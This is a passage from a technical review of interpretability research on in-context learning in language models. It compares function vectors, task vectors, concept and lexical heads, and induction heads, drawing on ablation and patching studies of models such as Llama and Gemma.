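Each position in the prompt had one weight, the same for every prompt in a batch. In the main model, Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum closely matched the real vector. Their mean cosine similarity was at least 0.925 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). The mean R-squared was at least 0.875, meaning the sum accounted for at least 87.5 percent of the variation on average. Vectors for the same task tend to be alike anyway, so the high cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger evidence is that the rebuilt vector, added to prompts without demonstrations, recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

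In ordinary prompts, the FV heads attend more to later demonstrations. Wang and colleagues then mixed in ambiguous demonstrations, such as "cut -> cut", which fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". In prompts with ten past-tense demonstrations, of which three were unambiguous, those three received 61 percent of the heads' attention to the demonstrations. When the researchers stopped the demonstrations from exchanging information, the share was 32 percent, close to the 30 percent they would get by chance.

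This exchange could improve the vector by changing the heads' attention weights or the information the heads carry. Wang and colleagues restored the exchange for only one of these at a time. Most of the improvement came from better attention weights, while changes to the information sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

They also asked whether the attention weights depend on the demonstrations or on the query. When they computed the last token's contribution to the weights from a prompt with demonstrations of an unrelated task, the heads' attention shifted from the unambiguous demonstrations to the ambiguous ones. Changing the query mostly altered the total attention to the demonstrations, except in capitalisation, where the query mattered more. In most of the ambiguous tasks, then, FV heads attend more to a demonstration because it identifies the task, whereas in the copying that Zhao and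 colleagues described, a model attends more to the demonstration that resembles the query. Both could happen in the same prompt through different heads.

### What a single vector can't do

If a vector is a weighted sum of demonstrations, it may behave like one blended demonstration. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose exactly this and derive a limit from it. Their proof concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out a step that makes ordinary attention weights add up to 1. Inputs and outputs are vectors x and y, and the task is to find the matrix that turns one into the other. With n demonstrations, a single layer's best estimate of that matrix is proportional to

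W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so its outputs all lie along one line. A sum of several terms can have a higher rank and map different inputs to different directions. A transplanted task vector supplies only one blended pair, x* and y*, so the estimate has a single term, y*x*ᵀ, and its output is a multiple of y* for every query.

This rules out most tasks that run in both directions. Suppose a rank-one matrix turns x into y and also y into x. Both are outputs, so they lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The matrix can therefore only copy x (y = x) or negate it (y = −x).

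Dong and colleagues looked for the same failure in Llama 7B. With ten demonstrations that switch letters between upper and lower case in both directions, such as "a -> A" and "B -> b", the model was always right. With a task vector it scored 55 percent, often giving the right letter in the wrong case. Separate vectors for each direction scored 91 and 99 percent. Task vectors did work in the two-way tests of copying (98 percent) and antonyms (73 percent, against 83 with normal prompting). The researchers link antonyms to the case y = −x, which assumes that the model represents opposites as roughly negatives of each other.

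The proof can't apply literally to a real model, because it would also rule out naming capital cities, where each country needs its own answer and the answers don't lie along one line. Real models can do this because their later layers can supply the facts. The two-way failure might also have a simpler cause. The first prompt has its own query, and by the last arrow the model may already have determined whether that query needs an uppercase or lowercase letter. The vector would then carry only one direction and be right about half the time.

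In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested how well a vector can work if it doesn't have to come from the model's own activations. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to adjust a vector so that correct answers to bare queries became more likely. Across seven tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, a trained vector at the middle layer scored 83.5 percent. At the same layer, a vector of Hendel and colleagues' kind scored 37.8 percent and a function vector 37.3 percent, while eight demonstrations gave slightly under 80 percent. The extracted vectors did much worse than in the original studies, perhaps because four of the tasks involved classifying whole sentences and because this comparison fixed the layer in advance.

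Trained vectors also worked in late layers, where extracted ones usually fail, so late layers can use a task vector if it has the right form. According to Yang and colleagues, an early vector decodes into unrelated words and the layers after it rotate it towards the words for the possible answers, while a late vector already points towards those words.

Much of what these vectors carry may be the set of possible answers. A vector trained on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46 percent on RTE, a similar test with the same labels, "true" and "false", and close to zero on the other tasks. Yang and colleagues interpret the RTE score as transfer between tasks that share labels, but it is no better than guessing between two labels, so the vector may have supplied the labels without the ability to choose between them.

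Accuracy is a blunt measure here, as it was for random labels. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) therefore measure how much the model's output probabilities under a task vector differ from those under real demonstrations. Smaller differences went with higher accuracy in all the classification tasks they examined. To reduce the difference, they then designed a task vector that is calculated from each query's hidden state. It raised average accuracy by 9.2 percent over earlier task vectors, which suggests that the effect of demonstrations varies somewhat between queries.

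Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain why a fixed addition misses something. One can split a head's output into a part from the demonstrations and a part from everything else:

u = w · u′ + b

Here u is the head's output, and u′ is what the output would be if the head ignored the demonstrations. The number w is the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and b is what the head brings in from the demonstrations. If a head puts 70 percent of its attention on the demonstrations, w is 0.3, so the demonstrations add b and also shrink u′ to 0.3 of its size. Adding a vector reproduces the addition of b but not the shrinking.

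The equation is exact for any single prompt. Averaging w and b over several prompts and applying the averages to new queries, at every head and at many positions, gives an approximation called a task operator. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Query alone | Task vector (Hendel and colleagues' method) | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
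| Translation | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 |

The advantage comes partly from rescaling and partly from where the operator acts. In Qwen3 4B, the operator scored 39.1 percent on reversing a sequence, but only 7.8 percent when Xiong and colleagues applied it just at the fixed tokens of the prompt's template. So on this task most of the gain came from acting at more positions, including the tokens of the sequence itself. At the template tokens, the scaling and the addition each scored zero on translation when used alone, but 67.2 percent together. But an ordinary task vector scored 43.8 percent on translation in this model, so rescaling isn't essential to every method. It seems hard to maintain that one vector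 at one position holds everything a model takes from its demonstrations.

### Triggering a task and learning one

A successful transplant shows that a vector is enough to make the model do the task, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that vector. For *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on prompts about factual relations, patching in a subspace with only 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. This restored 78.8 percent of the accuracy lost by corrupting the prompt. Patching in all the remaining dimensions restored none, and random subspaces of the same size had little effect. The researchers warn, however, that such patching can steer a model without identifying what the original computation used.

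Trained vectors are a stronger example of the same point, since they work very well even though the model never produced them. The conflicting-task test is better evidence that the model normally uses such vectors, because the model had real demonstrations available and still mostly followed the vector. But only removing the FV heads can show whether the model needs them. A different prompt format may also produce a different vector for the same task.

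A transplant also doesn't show that the model learned the mapping from its prompt. The antonym vector makes GPT-J give opposites for words that weren't in the demonstrations. Ten word pairs can't contain the opposite of every other word, so the model must get these answers from its weights. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references in a computer program, which call up a procedure without performing it. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is task recognition. All 18 of Hendel and colleagues' tasks, and the six that Todd and colleagues concentrated on, could easily have appeared in the training data.

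The two-way letter task is closer to something new, because people rarely switch the case of every letter in ordinary text. Demonstrations worked perfectly on this task, but the vector barely beat chance. This might mean that a single vector can call up a familiar task but can't hold a new one. However, each direction is familiar by itself, and the result has other possible explanations. The private messages that Kossen and colleagues used would make a better test, because no model could have learned in training who wrote them. If a vector taken from labelled messages made a model identify who wrote new ones, it would have to carry something the model had learned from the prompt.

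## Whether one task has one internal representation

Researchers usually extract a function vector from a prompt that lists input-output pairs in English. If a model has one general representation of "give the opposite", it should produce much the same vector when the pairs are in French, when the prompt is a multiple-choice quiz, or when an instruction replaces the demonstrations. Two studies have tested this, one by changing the format of the demonstrations and the other by comparing demonstrations with instructions. Both found that function vectors depend heavily on how the prompt presents the task.

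This may mean that the model represents a single task in several separate ways. Alternatively, a function vector may mix the task with the form of the answer, and the model may have a representation common to all the prompts elsewhere.

### The same relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translations, past tenses, plurals, categories (an apple is a fruit) and causes with their effects. They presented each relation in three formats, which for antonyms look roughly like this:

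```
hot -> cold
rich ->

chaud -> froid
riche ->

hot: (a) tall (b) cold (c) late (d) green -> (b)
rich: (a) quiet (b) flat (c) poor (d) early ->
```

The real prompts had three or five demonstrations, and the foreign-language ones were in French or Spanish. The researchers ran all 1,050 prompts through two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion). They found the FV heads by patching, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged each head's score over all three formats so that no format had an advantage.

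In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by type of question and hardly at all by relation. Vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a similarity close to 0. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group when Opiełka and colleagues had the model write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the use of letters as answers does not alone explain the separation.

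### Finding heads that track the relation

The researchers then searched for heads whose output depends on the relation whatever the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that looks at which prompts a component treats as alike. Take four prompts: antonyms as a list, antonyms as a quiz, plurals as a list and plurals as a quiz. They make six pairs, and for each pair one can compute how similar a head's two outputs are. Here are invented values for two heads:

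| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym list, antonym quiz | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Plural list, plural quiz | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Antonym list, plural list | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym quiz, plural quiz | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Antonym list, plural quiz | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym quiz, plural list | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The head's score is the rank correlation between its column and the "same relation" column. The many ties in the "same relation" column limit the maximum score here to 0.83, which Head A gets. Head B, which responds to the format, gets 0. In the real analysis, each head had about 550,000 pairs.

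Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the heads with the highest scores and called the result a concept vector. The top five concept heads and the top five FV heads did not overlap in any of the four models, but two random sets of five from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would almost never overlap either. The two top-20 lists shared at most four heads in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, when chance would give about 10. So the leading heads are different, but a head that tracks the relation is somewhat more likely than average to also affect the answer.

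### The "salty" case

To see what the two kinds of vector do, the researchers gave the models prompts with three antonym pairs, then two translations from English to French, then a query. When the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally continued with the translation. It gave a probability of 49 percent to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2 percent to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector to steer the model back to antonyms. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

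| | Vector from English lists | Vector from French lists | Vector from English quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts made the tokens "su" and "dou" more likely. These begin "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so the vector carried both the relation and the language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts made the bracket before an answer letter more likely. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts increased French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests that the vectors carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language.

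Concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats in all four models. Their effects also depended on the prompt's language. When the example pairs were in Spanish, a concept vector from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely. But concept vectors had almost no effect on a query without example pairs. They aren't task vectors, because they strengthen a relation already in the prompt and can't introduce one.

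### What near-orthogonal vectors can share

It is tempting to conclude that the antonym vectors from a list and a quiz have nothing in common. That doesn't follow. Suppose that every function vector is a sum of two parts:

v = format part + relation part

Suppose the format part of v has length 3, the relation part has length 1, and all the different parts are at right angles to one another. The squared length of v is then 9 + 1 = 10. Two vectors that share only a format have a cosine similarity of 9/10, and two that share only a relation have a cosine similarity of 1/10. This is very close to the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, even though the relation part in this example is identical in every format.

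As Opiełka and colleagues argue, a shared representation of the relation would show up in the cosine similarity, but a strong format signal could make it look negligible. Subtracting the average vector for each format first would make the comparison fairer. The steering test has a similar weakness, because the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 in this model, which also magnified any information they contained about brackets or French.

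One of their own controls points to a shared part. They took a head's average output from quiz prompts and patched it into English lists with corrupted demonstrations. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. Patching from French lists raised it more, by 41 points, but the quiz output evidently carried some information about the relation that the model could use in a list. Patching outputs from English lists into a corrupted quiz raised the probability of the right answer by 2 points at most. FV heads had the largest effects in these tests too, and none of the top concept heads matched them.

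### Demonstrations and instructions

Brown and colleagues also counted following an instruction as in-context learning, so it matters whether the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries and their capitals produce the same representation. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt for about 50 simple tasks, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

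Davidson and colleagues had to change the usual method because an instruction has no input-output pairs to shuffle. They had a large model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. Instead of shuffling prompts, they replaced the instruction with unhelpful text: random tokens, snippets of Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They matched this text to the original instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned it. Otherwise they followed Todd and colleagues, and built each vector from the 20 best heads.

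In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. But most of the heads differed from those found with demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered about 85 percent of queries correctly with either kind of prompt, yet only 4 of its top 20 heads were on both lists. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, 7 of the top 20 were. Chance would give fewer than one shared head, so the two mechanisms do partly overlap.

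Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. But in a control, adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models. Part of the gain therefore came from making a larger total change to the model's activations, which weakens the evidence that the two vectors carry different information.

Better evidence for a difference comes from mixing the two procedures. Davidson and colleagues identified heads using instructions, then built vectors from those heads' outputs on demonstrations. They also did the reverse. All these hybrids did worse than ordinary function vectors, but the first kind usually did so by a smaller margin. Heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

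Function vectors from demonstrations worked well in base models, which have learned only to predict text, but those from instructions were much more effective after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training left the number of shared heads unchanged, so it seems to have added or strengthened a mechanism for instructions without rebuilding the one for demonstrations. Instruction vectors from the trained assistants also worked in three of the base models, which suggests that those models could already use such vectors but had trouble forming them.

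The researchers acknowledge that a common representation may exist even though their method didn't find one. They looked only at function vectors, and a task vector taken from the whole residual stream might give a different result.

### Looking elsewhere for a shared representation

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined that possibility with a different set of heads. They converted each head's output into words and picked the heads whose top ten words included one that describes the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. One head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced "cities" for the capital-city task, whether the prompt used an instruction or demonstrations, and "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 percent of these "lexical task heads" were common to both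 kinds of prompt.

These heads also influence the answer. The researchers patched the heads' average outputs, at various strengths, into bare queries. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help. Patching in the outputs for the correct task recovered 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task, so the heads carry only part of the representation, and for some tasks a small part. The rule for selecting heads was also loose, because a head qualified if a single suitable word appeared in a tenth of the prompts. The rule works only for tasks that a word or two can describe.

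Yang, Li and colleagues use these heads to explain why accuracy varies so much with wording. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. In one failure, the task was to name a product's maker, but a demonstration paired the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, which is both its maker and its country. The model then answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, a film car made by Dodge. Compared with a clear demonstration, this one activated the heads for the maker task less strongly and those for the country task more strongly. Different prompts could therefore produce different results by activating one representation at different strengths.

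Models that take both text and images provide further evidence of shared task representations. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took task vectors from the residual stream, as Hendel and colleagues had. In the model Idefics2, vectors from text and image examples grouped mainly by task. When they moved a vector from text examples such as "Greece : Athens" to a picture-only query, the model averaged 51 percent over six tasks, compared with 43 percent when the prompt contained image examples and 18 percent when it contained the text examples. A vector from an instruction did about as well as one from five examples, and the average of the two did better than either. So vectors can be similar enough to replace each other and still carry somewhat different information.

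Vectors from the residual stream also include whatever earlier concept heads or lexical heads have added. This may be why Luo and colleagues found more in common than Davidson and colleagues, who summed the outputs of 20 heads. Function vectors themselves may also be less tied to language in some tasks than the "salty" case suggests. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that function vectors for detecting emotions carry over between languages.

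Examining a single token position may also miss part of a task's representation. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models sometimes spread a task over several tokens. For some tasks, such as keeping track of a changing state, no single token that the researchers examined represented the whole task.

### A subspace for concepts

Another candidate is a subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a reverse-dictionary task, in which the model reads a description such as "dried grape" and supplies the word "raisin". In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found that the middle and late layers share a subspace of about 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions. Representational similarity analysis showed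 that the pattern of similarities between concepts in this subspace stayed roughly the same when the researchers changed the demonstrations. The patterns from different sets of demonstrations matched more closely as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 24.

The model appears to use this subspace. Xu and colleagues corrupted the descriptions in the demonstrations, which lowered the right word's log-probability. Patching in only the subspace recovered up to 91 percent of that loss, while random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, cutting the right word's probability to less than 37 percent of its previous value. The probability didn't fall to zero, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer.

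The researchers could also transfer the difference between two concepts from one set of demonstrations to another. After they rotated the two subspaces to line up, adding this difference shifted the model's output from one word towards the other almost as well as a difference taken from the same demonstrations. They found similar results for antonyms, capitals and two other tasks. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the real one.

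This result is limited evidence for the second reading, which requires an abstract structure that affects the answer and survives a change of prompt. The prompts differed only in their demonstrations, which all had the same format, so the study doesn't show whether a list and a quiz share the structure. The subspace also may not represent the task. To find it, Xu and colleagues subtracted the average over all queries and looked for directions in which the queries differed. A signal for "supply the word for this description" would be much the same for every query, so the subtraction would largely remove it. What remains is mostly information about which concept the model is representing. The patched prompts also kept the original query, so the patch may have carried over the answer. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the query.

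### Which reading fits better

The second reading explains more of the results. Function vectors mix the task with the form of the answer, and lexical heads and the image experiments both show that very different prompts share information about a task, which can change the answer. A head's output from a quiz helped with a corrupted list, which should not have happened if list and quiz prompts led to wholly separate representations.

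But the second reading also requires the shared representation to lie elsewhere, and the evidence for this is weaker. Concept vectors are the most consistent across formats, yet they can't start a task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to FV heads, which carry it out, or that they might be a backup the model hardly uses when the FV heads are working. Patching can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because it tests whether a head can restore a task by itself. Disabling the concept heads would be more informative. If they feed the FV heads, function vectors should get weaker, and if they are a backup, little should change until the FV heads are disabled too.

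The first reading is most plausible for instructions and demonstrations, because their main heads differ and one route improves greatly with a kind of training that the other hardly needs. But the two routes share several heads, and the lexical heads are some evidence that they also share part of their content.

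## Removing attention heads: copying against function vectors

Transplants don't show whether a model needs its FV heads, so researchers also use ablation. Olsson and colleagues first used it in 2022 to support their proposal that induction heads, which copy earlier text, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Three years later, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and FV heads separately and concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on FV heads. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because the 2022 claim was about the token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy.

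### How an induction head copies

If a text contains "The cat sat" and later "The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" makes "sat" more likely. (Treat each word as one token.) The difficulty is that the vector for "sat" initially contains nothing about "cat", so a head that simply compares tokens would match the first "cat" and not the word after it. Transformers get around this with two heads in different layers:

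1. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the position just before. At "sat", it adds the information that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with this added information at every earlier position. The second "cat" matches what the first head added at "sat", so the induction head attends to "sat" and raises its probability.

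*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a model with one layer can't do this because the second step needs the result of the first. The rule also doesn't depend on which words are involved, so it works just as well for two random tokens that never occurred together in training.

Researchers use this fact to identify induction heads. They give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measure how much attention each head puts on the right place:

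induction score = average attention from the second copy of a token to whatever followed its first copy

Olsson and colleagues also required that the head raise the probability of the token it attends to. Many later studies, including the two main ones below, use only the attention score. In those studies, a head that attends to the right token can count as an induction head even if it does not copy that token.

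### The case that copying does most of the work

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the token-loss difference gained over 75 percent of its final value and the overall loss showed a bump. One-layer models never improved much at using earlier text. The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

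Two things can happen together without one causing the other. As the researchers note, this may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which could enable induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. A head decides where to attend by comparing a vector at the current position with a vector called a key at each earlier one. For induction, the key must reflect the previous token, so they mixed each key with the one before it:

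new key = s × key at this position + (1 − s) × key at the previous position

Each head has its own value of s, set during training, between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement, though large models may achieve it in other ways.

The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. They had no such results for their largest models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

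| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for large models rests partly on heads that do more than copy exact words. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also worked on a sentence repeated in English, French and German. It attended to the earlier word that corresponded to the next word in the translation, even when the word order differed. Another head handled a made-up code in which a month and an animal meant 0, a month and a fruit meant 1, and so on. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These heads seem to match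 by meaning, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much in-context learning depends on them. Later work on concepts and variables explores this kind of matching further.

Direct tests in larger models came later. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance when all their induction heads were disabled. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. But these sequences have no meaning, so it isn't surprising that copying is essential for predicting them.

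Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured how disabling induction heads affects few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One task was to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they don't. In another, the label depended on the categories of two words, so that a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") were "Foo" and a piece of furniture and a profession were "Bar". The query's combination of words never appeared in the demonstrations. Crosbie and Shutova disabled the top 1 or 3 percent of induction heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads in the same layers. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations, where guessing gives 50.

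| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

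One percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B is only about ten, so the effect on the letter task is very large. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1 percent of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. When it classified film reviews by sentiment, removing the induction heads cut the gain by 113 percent, so the demonstrations now slightly lowered accuracy.

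They also tested whether these heads matter because of induction, by leaving the heads in place but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3 percent, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the attention usually hurt performance more than removing the heads did.

These results show that induction heads matter for classification. But the answer in a classification prompt is usually a label that already appears among the demonstrations, so the prompt format itself makes copying useful. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that disabling one mechanism cannot show that it is the only one. They also did not check whether any of their induction heads were FV heads.

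### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt checked this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They gave every attention head an induction score and an FV score, the patching score Todd and colleagues had used to pick their heads. To avoid choosing and testing heads on the same tasks, they used 26 tasks to find the FV heads and 19 others to measure accuracy.

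They classed the top 2 percent of heads by each score as induction heads and FV heads, respectively. In seven of the 12 models, no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20, so a 5 percent overlap is one head. FV heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

Yet the two scores are correlated. In most models, the typical FV head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score. This makes it misleading to remove heads based on one score alone. Suppose a researcher removes the 50 heads with the highest induction scores and accuracy drops by 20 points. If five of those heads also have high FV scores, they could be responsible for the entire drop.

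Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads without correcting for this. Removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads, much as Crosbie and Shutova had found. As they removed more heads, up to 20 percent of the total, the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads became more similar because the sets of removed heads increasingly overlapped.

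They then repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2 percent of FV heads when removing induction heads, and kept the top 2 percent of induction heads when removing FV heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced it a lot, and the difference between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which helps explain why earlier work on small models emphasised induction.

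The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern in most models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, although this gap shrank as models grew.

At face value, this resembles a double dissociation, because removing FV heads mainly damages one score and removing induction heads mainly damages the other. It also reconciles much of the earlier evidence, since Olsson and colleagues had measured the score that depends more on induction. It doesn't fully explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy. Some of their induction heads may also have been FV heads, as Yin and Steinhardt suspect. The tasks also differed. The 2024 study used only classification tasks with a few recurring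 labels, while the 2025 average includes many tasks, such as translation, where the answer usually isn't in the prompt. Copying may matter more for the classification tasks, and an average over many tasks could hide this.

### Do copying heads turn into FV heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight training checkpoints for each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores then levelled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened slowly until the end of training. Many heads that finished as strong FV heads had begun with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

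Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads appeared, and kept rising gradually. The early gains may therefore have come from copying, even though the fully trained models hardly rely on the purer induction heads for these tasks. Removing heads from early checkpoints could test this.

The researchers offer two conjectures for this history. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A model learns simple copying, develops a more effective mechanism from it, and then comes to depend on that mechanism instead. This fits the one-way change and the small effect of removing pure induction heads at the end of training. But some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, and the conjecture doesn't explain where they came from.

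The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because the head divides its attention among more functions, not because it has stopped copying. If so, FV heads without much induction should matter less, but removing those heads greatly reduced accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt treat this result as a serious problem for the conjecture. Some FV heads could still combine the two mechanisms, because a falling score on random tokens is compatible with either account.

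They suggested testing the first conjecture by suppressing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying. If "the Dursleys" had already appeared, for example, errors in completing it the second time did not count. The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7 percent of the training data, but it was no longer rewarded for copying them.

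The method suppressed copying. After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 13.3 percent for the altered model. A control model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5 percent, so the drop did not come from learning from fewer tokens. By the end of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had reached an attention score above 80 percent on repeated sequences, compared with only one head in the altered model. Six of the altered model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

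With five demonstrations, the altered model did about as well as the ordinary one on tasks that call for a new word, averaging 19.5 percent over 34 tasks compared with 20.6 percent. Şahin and colleagues found that FV heads still developed and still mattered for these tasks, so FV heads don't need strong copying to develop first. Some copying heads may still turn into FV heads in ordinary training, perhaps because they already attend to useful places. Weak copying could also be enough, since the altered model could still copy to some extent.

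The average conceals large differences between tasks. Here are some of the results, in percent:

| Task | Ordinary model | Copying suppressed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five words | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Find the person's name in a sentence | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Sentiment of a review | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Capital of a country | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Past tense of a verb | 55.3 | 78.2 |

The first two tasks have their answers in the query, so copying helps. Copying can also help with the sentiment task, even though it seems to require judgement, because the correct label usually appears in the demonstrations. A model can therefore get the right answer partly by copying a label. When every demonstration had a different label from the query's, the ordinary model dropped to 2.7 percent, while the altered one scored 36.8 percent. This result supports Crosbie and Shutova's finding that copying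 matters particularly for classification.

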